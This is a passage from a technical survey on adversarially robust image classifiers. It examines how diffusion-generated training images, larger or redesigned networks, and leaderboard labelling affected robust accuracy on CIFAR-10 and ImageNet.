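After Tiny Images was withdrawn, researchers turned to generative models, which learn from a set of images and produce new ones like them. On a WRN-70-16, generated images and the longer training they make possible raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 70.69%, a larger gain than real photographs had given. This is puzzling because the generators learned from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, so they added no new observations.

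The clearest evidence that generated images help comes from training without any real images. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, trained a ResNet-18 on a million generated images and tested it on CIFAR-10's real test images. It reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 48.7% for the same network trained on the real training set. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, got a similar result with a WRN-28-10, which scored 58.43% after training on generated images alone and 54.44% after training on real ones. Few people had expected this, because the common view was that generated images are too similar to one another to train a better classifier.

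### The recipe

The most successful generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise added to training images. To produce a new image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of many steps. DDPM, a diffusion model from 2020, was the standard choice in 2021. EDM, from 2022, produces better images in fewer steps.

Each generated image then needs a label, which an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 can supply, as it did for Carmon and colleagues' photographs. A class-conditional generator avoids this step because it produces images of a class chosen in advance. Some groups also filter the images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated five million images for their sets of one million and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. They did not filter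 their larger sets.

Adversarial training then runs on a mixture of real and generated images:

$$\min_\theta\;\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, \hat y)\Big]$$

Here α is the share of real images in each batch and ŷ is the label assigned to a generated image. In their main experiments, Gowal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used the TRADES loss instead of the plain loss written here. An epoch is still 50,000 images, regardless of how many have been generated, so with α = 0.3 it contains 15,000 real and 35,000 generated images. Over 400 epochs, the network trains on each real image 120 times and, if there are a million generated images, on each of those 14 times.

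### Less robust overfitting

Generated images may help because they prevent the network from memorising its training set. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of EDM images and compared its AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
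| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 10 million | 396 | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, robust accuracy falls by 9.08 points after epoch 91, and the network ends up almost 60 points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images. With half a million generated images, robust accuracy does not fall.

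Reduced overfitting can explain only part of the benefit, because early stopping already avoids the fall in accuracy. A million generated images raise accuracy at the end of training by 18.21 points. Early stopping alone would have recovered 9.08 of these, and the other 9.13 are a gain over the best checkpoint without generated images. Part of that gain probably still comes from reduced overfitting, since a network that stops at epoch 91 has less time to learn than one that keeps improving for 400 epochs.

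The generator also has to be good enough. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) tested a million images from each of three generators, and only those from DDPM prevented robust overfitting.

### Images that fill the gaps

The other explanation is that generated images cover parts of the distribution that lie between the training images. Ordinary augmentation, such as cropping an image or blending two of them, produces images close to the originals. A good generator can produce a plausible image of a ship that is not a near copy of any in the training set, and the network then has to be robust to small perturbations of that image as well.

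The usual measure of generated-image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares real and generated images through the features that Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, computes for them. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of those features, with subscripts r for real and g for generated images, then:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\,(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

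A lower FID is better, and identical means and covariances give zero. FID has a weakness for this purpose because a generator that copied the training set would score almost perfectly but add nothing new.

Gowal and colleagues therefore added their own test. They took 10,000 images each from the training set, the test set and a generator, and found each generated image's nearest neighbour among all these images in Inception's feature space. Ideally, a third of the neighbours would come from each set. Too many from the training set suggest copying, and too many from the generator suggest that its images are unrealistic or too similar to each other. The last column below gives the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained with a million images from each generator. Without generated images, its robust accuracy is 54.44%.

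| Generator | FID | Neighbour in training set | In test set | Among generated | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 60.73% |

BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks, which are trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. VDVAE learns to compress images into a code and rebuild them from it. For the Gaussian fit, the crudest of the five, Gowal and colleagues computed a mean and covariance for each class and drew random images from that distribution. The results look like coloured blurs, but even these seemed to help a little, adding 0.93 points, although accuracy without generated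 images varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.39.

For comparison, 90% of the images made by mixup, which blends pairs of training images, had their nearest neighbour in the training set. This fits the idea that augmented images stay too close to the originals. The neighbour test separates the best generators less well. Images from StyleGAN2 and DDPM have similar neighbours, and StyleGAN2 has the better FID, but DDPM's images give 2.56 points more robust accuracy.

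### What the generator has to get right

Gowal and colleagues stated four conditions for generated images to work as well as unlimited real ones:

1. The classifier that labels the images must be right on every realistic image.
2. The generator must produce images with the same probabilities as the real distribution.
3. The generator must not produce adversarial examples for the labelling classifier, meaning images within ε of a realistic one that the classifier labels differently.
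4. The generator must have some chance of producing images in every region where realistic images occur.

For a network of limited size, conditions 1 and 2 are enough, because training on generated images is then the same problem as training on real ones. A network of unlimited size needs only conditions 1, 3 and 4. It can fit every generated image and its surroundings perfectly, so the generator can produce some kinds of image more often than others, as long as it produces every kind. This may be why even coloured blurs can help.

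No real system meets these conditions exactly, but training still works when the violations are fairly large. Gowal and colleagues labelled generated images with a classifier that was 95.68% accurate on the test set. When they replaced it with one that was 74.47% accurate, a WRN-70-16 trained with DDPM images still reached 59.83% robust accuracy.

Sehwag and colleagues asked how much robustness carries over from a "proxy distribution", such as a generator's output, to the real one. For a classifier h and a distribution D, they defined average robustness as the expected distance from an image to the nearest input that h gets wrong:

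$$\mathrm{Rob}(h, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{h(x')\ne y} d(x, x')\Big]$$

They then proved that, if the classes are equally common in both distributions,

$$\big|\,\mathrm{Rob}(h, D_{\text{generated}}) - \mathrm{Rob}(h, D_{\text{real}})\,\big| \;\le\; W(D_{\text{real}}, D_{\text{generated}})$$

W is a conditional Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest average distance the generated images in a class would have to move for their distribution to match the real one, averaged over the classes. The bound holds because moving an image changes its distance to the nearest error by at most the distance moved. If W were 1/255 and the generated images were on average 10/255 from the nearest error, the real images would be on average at least 9/255 from the nearest error.

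The bound suggests how a generator can help without new real images. A network trained on 50,000 real images has too few examples, so its robustness transfers badly to new images. Millions of generated images make the sample large enough, but their distribution differs slightly from that of real images. Generated images help when this mismatch causes less error than the shortage of real images.

Gowal and colleagues measured the second error fairly directly. A WRN-28-10 trained only on a million DDPM images was 5.74 points less robust on real test images than on unseen DDPM images. The same network trained on BigGAN images reached about 95% robust accuracy on unseen BigGAN images and 43.34% on real ones, a difference of 51.61 points. BigGAN's images were apparently too uniform for the network to learn much from them.

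W is very hard to compute from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues used a substitute called ARC. They trained a classifier to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker perturbed both, and measured how quickly its accuracy fell towards 50% as ε grew. Even a four-layer network could recognise every generator's output almost perfectly when there was no attacker, but under attack DDPM's images became indistinguishable from real ones at very small ε. ARC ranked seven generators in the same order as the robust accuracy their images gave a ResNet-18. FID ranked a StyleGAN model above DDPM, although the StyleGAN images gave 45.0% robust accuracy and DDPM's gave 53.1%. The test was limited to seven generators and one small network. ARC also gives only a lower bound on W, so a low value does not guarantee that robustness will transfer.

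Neither argument explains how a generator can learn the distribution well enough from 50,000 images. A generator would not help in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, because it would learn the average of the training images, and a classifier trained on its output would end up with weights that could have been computed directly from those images. The gains on CIFAR-10 therefore suggest that adversarial training uses its 50,000 images poorly and that a diffusion model captures some of the information that adversarial training misses.

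If a diffusion model learns something about images that a classifier would otherwise miss, its internal features might be useful for training as well as its images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) tests this by also training the classifier to align its internal features with those of a diffusion model. This improved adversarial training consistently across settings and datasets. The diffusion model's features were themselves partly robust, which fits this idea.

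### From one million images to 100 million

Four versions of the WRN-70-16 show how much generated images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first, from October 2020, was trained only on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Generated images | Generator | Batch size | Epochs | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | none | – | 512 | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million | DDPM | 1,024 | 800 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
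| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million | DDPM | 1,024 | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | EDM | 1,024 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Rebuffi and colleagues gained 7.06 points, but they also used CutMix, an augmentation that replaces part of one image with part of another. CutMix alone gave 60.07%, a figure also reported in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, by Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021). Generated images alone gave 63.58%, and the two together gave 64.20%. Longer training does not explain the gain, because 400 epochs with neither gave only 57.17%. The million DDPM images therefore added about 6.4 points, and CutMix added another 0.6.

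At that stage, generated images still helped less than photographs. Rebuffi and colleagues' WRN-70-16 reached 65.88% robust accuracy with half a million images from Tiny Images and no CutMix, 2.30 points more than with a million DDPM images.

The next step, to 66.10%, used 100 times as many images and 2.5 times as many epochs, so we can't tell from the table which change mattered. The 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images come to 100 million, including real ones, so the network could not have used all the images more than once.

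The last step is the best test of the generator. Wang and colleagues kept the batch size and number of epochs the same, used half as many images, and still gained 4.59 points in robust accuracy and 4.51 in clean accuracy. They also applied label smoothing and changed the share of real images, but in their experiments the first added 0.52 points and the second at most 0.20, so most of the gain must come from EDM's better images and more reliable labels.

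A comparison on the smaller WRN-28-10 supports this. All three of these networks trained for 800 epochs with batches of 1,024:

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 million from DDPM | 60.73% |
| 500,000 from Tiny Images | 63.05% |
| 1 million from EDM | 63.96% |

Training on EDM's images raised robust accuracy about three points more than training on DDPM's, and slightly more than training on real photographs. But there were fewer photographs, their labels were less reliable, and 5 to 10% of them were irrelevant, so the result doesn't show that a generated image is better than a photograph.

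Generated images can also make up for a network's smaller size. With 100 million DDPM images, Gowal and colleagues' PreActResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, scored 58.50%, compared with 50.64% without any. That beat the 57.14% scored by the October 2020 WRN-70-16, which has 267 million parameters. However, CutMix alone raises the larger network's score to 60.07%, above the smaller network's.

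Generated images also help on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 rose from 30.03% without generated images to 34.64% with a million from DDPM and 42.67% with 50 million from EDM. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, a WRN-28-10 improved from 56.83% to 64.01%.

### Number, quality and training time

The record networks changed several things at once, and Wang and colleagues' experiments on the WRN-28-10 help to separate the effects. With training fixed at 400 epochs, the first million generated images added 8.98 points at the best checkpoint, and the next 49 million added only 1.18. They attributed the small later gain to the network being too small to make use of so many images.

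Longer training raised robust accuracy when there were plenty of generated images. With 20 million images and batches of 2,048, robust accuracy at the best checkpoint was 63.69% after 400 epochs, 65.66% after 800, 67.14% after 1,600 and 67.31% after 2,400. Most of the 3.62-point gain came before epoch 1,600. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. The benefit of long training therefore depends on the images, so the gain shouldn't be credited to either alone.

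To study image quality, Wang and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps in EDM for a class-conditional generator and an unconditional one. An ordinary classifier had to label the unconditional generator's images. Each network used a million images.

| Steps | FID, conditional | Robust | FID, unconditional | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.477 | 62.81% | 2.637 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.824 | 63.35% | 1.963 | 62.45% |
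| 40 | 1.883 | 63.03% | 2.011 | 62.24% |

Within each column, a lower FID goes with higher robust accuracy. The effect is small in this range, but it is probably real, because five repeated runs varied by only 0.12 points. Very poor images lower accuracy much more. With five steps, the conditional generator's FID was 35.54 and robust accuracy fell below 58%.

FID does not explain why the conditional generator's images help more than the unconditional generator's. At 40 steps, the conditional generator's FID is only 0.08 lower than the unconditional generator's at 20 steps, but its images raise robust accuracy by 0.58 points more. More reliable labels may be the reason, since the classifier that labelled the unconditional images was wrong on almost 4% of real test images. FID therefore seems a reasonable guide for comparing versions of one diffusion model but a poor one for comparing different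 kinds of generator.

Augmentation adds little when the generated images are already good. With a million EDM images, none of the five augmentations that Wang and colleagues tried beat ordinary cropping and flipping, and CutMix lowered robust accuracy by 0.54 points. This may be because augmentation and generated images both mainly fill gaps in the training set, and EDM images fill them better.

For their 73.71% network, Bartoldson and colleagues later went further on number, quality and training time.

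### Is "no extra data" a fair label?

RobustBench lists these networks as using no extra data. This is literally true of the three WRN-70-16 results on CIFAR-10 above, because no generator, filter or labelling classifier behind them was trained on outside images. Rebuffi and colleagues confirmed with the developers of the DDPM model that it was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. The classifier that labelled the images for Gowal and colleagues was also trained only on that set. Wang and colleagues state that their EDM model for CIFAR-10 used no external data, and their filtering classifier was also trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

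Choosing a generator or its settings by FID indirectly uses some information from outside images, because FID relies on the Inception network, which was trained on ImageNet. This probably matters little on CIFAR-10, where the choice between 15 and 40 steps changed robust accuracy by about 0.3 points.

The label could be misleading on other datasets, such as Tiny ImageNet. A WRN-28-10 scored 21.56% there without generated images. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet raised this to 23.40%, while adding a million from one trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. Most of the larger gain therefore came from the outside photographs used to train the generator. Wang and colleagues disclosed this, and Gowal and colleagues had already used an ImageNet generator for the same dataset. But a leaderboard rule that covers only the classifier's own training images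 would not detect this use of outside data.

Even on CIFAR-10, the label doesn't show how much computation a result required. At Wang and colleagues' reported speeds, generating 50 million images takes about four and a half days on four A100 processors, and training the WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs takes about two weeks on eight. These times exclude training the generator. "No outside images" would be a more accurate label, with the number of generated images in a separate column. Readers could then see that the 57.14% and 70.69% results used the same 50,000 photographs but very different amounts of training.

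## How much came from larger and redesigned networks?

The 2017 baseline has about 46 million parameters, and the 2024 record holder has about 366 million. With the same training images, making a WideResNet about seven times larger raises robust accuracy by roughly 2.4 to 3.5 points. Redesigning a WideResNet without enlarging it usually adds 0.5 to 1.5 points. One unverified result for a vision transformer suggests that a different kind of network could add more.

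### Why attacked images need a larger network

To explain why robustness requires a larger network, Mądry and colleagues used an example with two classes of points that a straight line can separate. If an attacker can move each point by up to ε along each axis, every point becomes a square, and the line may cut through some squares. A boundary that keeps every square on the correct side has to bend around their corners, and representing it takes a larger network.

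"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested the effect of network size using MNIST's handwritten digits. The smallest network had two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, and each later network was twice the size of the one before. With ordinary training, even small networks learned to recognise the digits, but with PGD training the small networks gave every image the same label. The loss on attacked images fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, a residual network ten times wider than the standard one also had a lower loss under attack.

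*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had already reported a similar pattern for networks between half and twice the normal size. With adversarial training, larger networks were consistently more robust to one-step attacks, but not always to iterative attacks. Without adversarial training, robustness peaked at an intermediate size.

Larger networks can fit a more complicated boundary, but that can't fully explain why very large ones do better. Schmidt and colleagues' wide network already classified nearly all its attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images. A larger network that scores higher on the test images must therefore also generalise better.

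### What size adds on the same images

Gowal and colleagues trained twelve WideResNets of different depths and widths with plain PGD training, first on CIFAR-10 alone and then with 500,000 extra real images. The table gives robust accuracy for seven of them.

| Network | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| WRN-28-15 | 51.79% | 59.81% |
| WRN-28-20 | 51.78% | 59.90% |
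| WRN-34-20 | 52.91% | 60.90% |
| WRN-46-10 | 52.02% | 59.40% |
| WRN-46-15 | 52.74% | 60.56% |
| WRN-46-20 | 53.24% | 61.14% |

Robust accuracy rises from the smallest network to the largest by 2.44 points without extra images and 2.73 points with them. The 0.29-point difference is about as large as the normal variation between runs, so network size seems to help robust accuracy about equally in both settings. Clean accuracy also rises, by 2.37 points without extra images and 1.15 points with them.

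In the networks that Gowal and colleagues trained with their full set of improvements, going from a WRN-34-20 to a WRN-70-16 without extra images added only 0.32 points of robust accuracy (56.82% to 57.14%). With extra images, going from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-70-16 added 3.11 points (62.76% to 65.87%). These results don't establish that larger networks help only when data is plentiful, because the first step multiplies the number of parameters by 1.4 and the second by 7.4.

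Scores from other papers by the same group support the view that a larger network helps by a similar amount with or without added images. Without them, a WRN-28-10 scored 54.44% in the group's 2021 work, 2.70 points below the WRN-70-16. With a million generated images, networks of these two sizes scored 60.73% and 64.20% in Rebuffi and colleagues' work, a difference of 3.47 points. These comparisons are less controlled than those in the table, because other training settings may differ.

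Network size accounts for about half of the record's 6.34-point rise in October 2020. Carmon and colleagues' WRN-28-10 had scored 59.53%. Gowal and colleagues raised that architecture's score by 3.23 points with better training, a different activation function and a new selection of images. Enlarging the network to a WRN-70-16 added the other 3.11 points.

Adding depth seems to use parameters better than adding width. A WRN-46-15 and a WRN-28-20 are nearly the same size, and both took about five hours to train, but the deeper one was ahead by 0.96 points without extra images and 0.66 with them. At 28 layers, raising the width factor from 15 to 20 added almost nothing.

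### The dispute over width

After Mądry and colleagues' work, most developers assumed that a wider network would be more robust. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) challenged this by splitting robust accuracy into two conditions. The classifier must label the clean image correctly, and no allowed perturbation may change the label. The paper calls the share of images that meet the second condition perturbation stability. A network can be perfectly stable without being accurate, for example by giving every image the same label.

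They trained 34-layer WideResNets with the TRADES loss, three times for each setting, and attacked them with 20-step PGD. The original TRADES paper set the penalty weight β to 6. The table compares this value with the best β for each width.

| Width | β | Clean | Stable | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
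| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At β = 6, wider networks are more accurate on clean images but less stable. Between widths 5 and 10 these effects roughly cancel, and the wider network is 0.27 points less robust. When each network uses its best β, the wider one is 0.82 points more robust. The two are then almost equally stable, and the wider one is still more accurate on clean images. An adapted version of plain PGD training gave the same pattern, with the width-10 network going from 0.75 points less robust than the width-5 network to 1.42 points more robust.

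Wider networks therefore do improve robustness, provided that developers increase the penalty weight β along with the width. Many had instead chosen β on a small network and kept it for the large one, because tuning a wide network takes a lot of compute.

Wu and colleagues proposed a way to choose β with less compute. They found a good β for a thin network, recorded the ratio between the clean loss and the penalty at the end of training, and then adjusted β while training the wide network to keep that ratio. For a WRN-34-10, this produced a β of 16.43 and 56.46% robust accuracy in 50 GPU hours. Trying six values by hand took 192 GPU hours and gave 56.43%.

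The gain also held up under AutoAttack. Their WRN-34-10 scored 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network, although they had also changed the learning-rate schedule. With extra real images, doubling the width of a WRN-28-10 raised the score from 60.02% to 61.84%. That gain of 1.82 points is close to the 1.49 points that Gowal and colleagues found for the same change with plain PGD training. (The leaderboard lists 60.65% for this paper, which may refer to a different network.)

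Wu and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason for the loss of stability. They proved that, in a simplified, fully connected network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input can grow at most with the square root of the width, so a network four times as wide may have gradients up to twice as steep. They also measured steeper gradients in wider networks during TRADES training, which the upper bound alone doesn't prove.

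### Fewer parameters in the last stage

*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examines where in a network the parameters should go. A WideResNet has three stages, each a series of residual blocks, which add their output to their input. The image's internal representation gets smaller from one stage to the next, while the number of channels doubles. Because the number of parameters in a block grows with the square of its channels, the last stage holds about three quarters of all parameters in a standard WRN-34-10.

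They trained 125 versions of this network, with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage, and tested them with 20-step PGD. Among versions with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy differed by as much as 6 points, and some of these beat versions with more than 80 million. The standard network, with five blocks in every stage, ranked 45th. The top five had one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and about half as many parameters as the standard network.

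Narrowing the last stage worked as well as shortening it. With widths of 10, 10 and 4, a network of 17 million parameters reached about 54%. But a network with the last stage removed completely scored 2 points lower than the standard network.

To separate design from size, Huang and colleagues doubled these widths to 20, 20 and 8 and compared the result, which they called WRN-34-R, with a standard WRN-34-12. The two have 68 and 66 million parameters. These are their AutoAttack scores at the best checkpoint:

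| Training | WRN-34-12 | WRN-34-R | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 49.18% | 50.03% | 0.85 |
| TRADES | 51.83% | 53.46% | 1.63 |
| MART | 51.21% | 52.48% | 1.27 |
| Carmon and colleagues' method, extra images | 60.96% | 61.56% | 0.60 |

Huang and colleagues claimed consistent gains of 1 to 3 points. Under AutoAttack, all four results are gains, but two are below one point. *RobArch* (2023) later found that a much shorter last stage also helps in networks with four stages.

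Their explanation uses the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. For a fully connected network with random weights, they derived this bound on its expected value L:

$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

Here h<sub>j</sub> is the width of layer j and σ<sub>j</sub> is the spread of its weights. If two neighbouring layers have 100 units each, their factor is 20σ, and if they have 400 units each, it is 40σ. The bound is the product of these factors over the layers, so it can grow very quickly with depth.

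This bound is weak evidence about real networks because training changes the weights, and developers normally start wider layers with smaller weights, which offsets much of the growth. The bound also can't explain why the last stage matters more than the others. To explain this, Huang and colleagues relied on measurements, which showed that WRN-34-R was more sensitive to perturbations than WRN-34-12 in its first two stages but less sensitive at its output. They suggested that the last stage has more influence because it is closest to the output.

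Huang and colleagues' claim that more parameters don't necessarily help is consistent with the results of Gowal and colleagues, who got higher scores by enlarging all three stages together. Huang and colleagues found that extra blocks help in the first two stages and hurt in the last. When they enlarged their own design evenly, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD also rose, from 54.07% with 4 million parameters to 54.99% with 17 million and 55.35% with 68 million. The second fourfold increase in parameters added much less accuracy than the first.

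### Changes inside the blocks

The simplest change to a block is a different activation function. The usual one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, which creates a sharp corner at zero, while SiLU is smooth. When Gowal and colleagues replaced ReLU with SiLU in a WRN-28-10, robust accuracy rose by 0.60 points without extra images and 1.13 with them. Softplus, which is also smooth, lowered it by 0.19 and 0.58 points respectively, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the gain. Gowal and colleagues used SiLU in their record networks.

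*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* combined many such changes in a family of networks called RobustResNets. Their blocks split convolutions into smaller groups and include squeeze-and-excitation, a small module that rescales each channel according to its average value over the image. A separate rule divides depth and width among the stages. Many block designs developed for ordinary training also improved adversarial training, sometimes after small changes.

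The best RobustResNet trained without extra images reached 61.10% robust accuracy, 1.03 points above the 60.07% that Rebuffi and colleagues got from a larger standard network, a WRN-70-16 trained with CutMix. The redesign probably accounts for much of the gain, but the two networks may also have been trained differently.

*Robust Principles* (2023), by Peng and colleagues, reduced the earlier findings to three rules. The ratio of width to depth should fall within a set range, the network should begin with overlapping convolutions instead of cutting the image into separate patches, and each block should include squeeze-and-excitation and a smooth activation function. A standard WideResNet for CIFAR-10 already begins with an overlapping convolution, so its gains presumably come from the first and third rules.

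Together, the rules raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 across several training methods and networks with 26 to 267 million parameters. A WRN-70-16 gained 1.31 points on CIFAR-10 (65.02% to 66.33%) and 0.96 on CIFAR-100 (37.77% to 38.73%).

The gain was smaller for the network that set the record. With 50 million generated images, the redesigned network scored 71.07%, only 0.38 points more than Wang and colleagues' standard WRN-70-16, a difference within sampling error. A better design may matter less when the training images are plentiful and good, but one pair of networks is not enough to establish that.

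In 2026, Gonçalves and colleagues reported a larger gain from their rescaling module, A3. Their lowest listed score for a ResNet-18 with A3 on CIFAR-10 is 49.27%. Without A3, the same network scored between 44.28% and 46.98% under AutoAttack, depending on the loss, so the module appears to add at least 2.29 points.

However, their baselines were weak. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, an unmodified ResNet-18 reached 50.49% with plain PGD training and averaged weights. A3 may therefore correct the same training shortcomings as weight averaging. As MeanSparse showed, a module that rescales internal values must also be tested with an attack adapted to it before its full gain can be accepted.

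### Vision transformers on small images

For several years, vision transformers did badly on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The XCiT-L12 from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) scores 57.58% with extra data, below the 59.53% that Carmon and colleagues' WRN-28-10 had scored three years earlier.

One likely reason is image size. The XCiT models were pre-trained on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which would divide a CIFAR-10 image into only four patches. The developers switched to 4 × 4 patches, which gives 64 per image, by using only two of the four convolutional layers at the start of the network. They then fine-tuned the model with TRADES, but the rest of the network had learned from patches that contained a very different amount of detail.

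The kind of extra data probably also mattered. XCiT was pre-trained on ImageNet before training on CIFAR-10. In earlier results for convolutional networks, such pre-training raised robust accuracy less than adding images similar to CIFAR-10's to the training set.

The transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues suggests that the design itself was not the problem. Its reported robust accuracy of 74.97% is 4.28 points higher than that of Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, which was trained with the same generated images and loss and had only slightly fewer parameters.

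If the result holds up, it is the largest gain from an architectural change in this literature, although training details may also have contributed.

### Diminishing returns from size

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) examined a large set of adversarially trained networks and found that robustness did not rise in proportion to model size, unlike performance in ordinary training. The paper also considered the environmental impact of ever larger models and argued that researchers should look beyond adding compute.

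The figures from Gowal and colleagues are consistent with this. Without extra images, enlarging the network about sevenfold cut its error rate on clean images by 16%, from 15.15% to 12.78%, but its error rate under attack by only 5%, from 49.20% to 46.76%. Size still helped, and a gain of two or three points has been enough to set a record. But *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that the earlier record network was too large for the compute used to train it.

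## What raised the score on ImageNet?

On the ImageNet list, the best robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 rose from 29.22% in 2019 to 59.68%. Better training and newer, larger networks explain most of the rise. Generated images, which drove the second rise on CIFAR-10, had no comparable role here. A 2024 network trained on over a billion web images has a reported score of 71.0%, but the list does not include it.

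### The record series

The first record holder was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from the Robustness software library (2019). *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) beat its score with a wider network, and the largest XCiT transformer took the record in 2022. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) then set a new record with Swin-L, a transformer that relates image patches within small windows. *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) holds the current record with a Swin-L trained in a different way.

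These scores come from the model list that Croce and colleagues published in May 2026:

| First published | Source | Network | Clean | Robust | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Robustness library | ResNet-50 | 62.56% | 29.22% | – |
| 2020 | Salman and colleagues | WRN-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% | 8.92 |
| September 2022 | XCiT | XCiT-L12 | 73.76% | 47.60% | 9.46 |
| February 2023 | Liu and colleagues | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% | 11.96 |
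| December 2023 | MIMIR | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% | 0.12 |

The last date is that of the preprint's first version. The list labels the network itself 2024, so it may have come later.

The largest increase on the leaderboard was about twelve points, by Liu and colleagues. *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, by Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, had already reported 53.50% for a ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, but the model's weights are not public and it is not on the leaderboard. If that result is counted, Liu and colleagues improved the record by about six points.

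*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models as of February 2025. Four were Liu and colleagues' networks, and three more were built on those networks' weights. MeanSparse, whose apparent gain on CIFAR-10 disappeared under a stronger attack, doesn't raise the score on ImageNet either. Its Swin-L scores 58.92%, below the original's 59.56%.

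### How the task differs from CIFAR-10

The ImageNet leaderboard uses a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10. One network from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) labels 75.9% of clean images correctly, 56.1% at 4/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Further training for the larger budget gave a best score of 33.2%. A score near 60% on ImageNet therefore doesn't mean that the problem is almost as close to solved as it is on CIFAR-10.

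Training on ImageNet also takes much more compute than training on CIFAR-10. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and the training set is about 26 times as large. Most groups therefore use one to three attack steps, whereas Mądry and colleagues used seven on CIFAR-10. Using fewer steps seems to lower accuracy only slightly. When Singh and colleagues trained a small network for 50 epochs, it reached 47.5% with two steps and 46.4% with one. With longer training, a third step added 0.70 points for the small network and 0.14 for a larger one.

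ImageNet provides about 1.28 million labelled photographs, so there was less need to find or generate more. The leading networks of early 2023 trained only on these. Developers can also download an ordinary ImageNet classifier and start adversarial training from its weights, so the network doesn't have to learn 1,000 classes and robustness at the same time.

### Larger networks help more than on CIFAR-10

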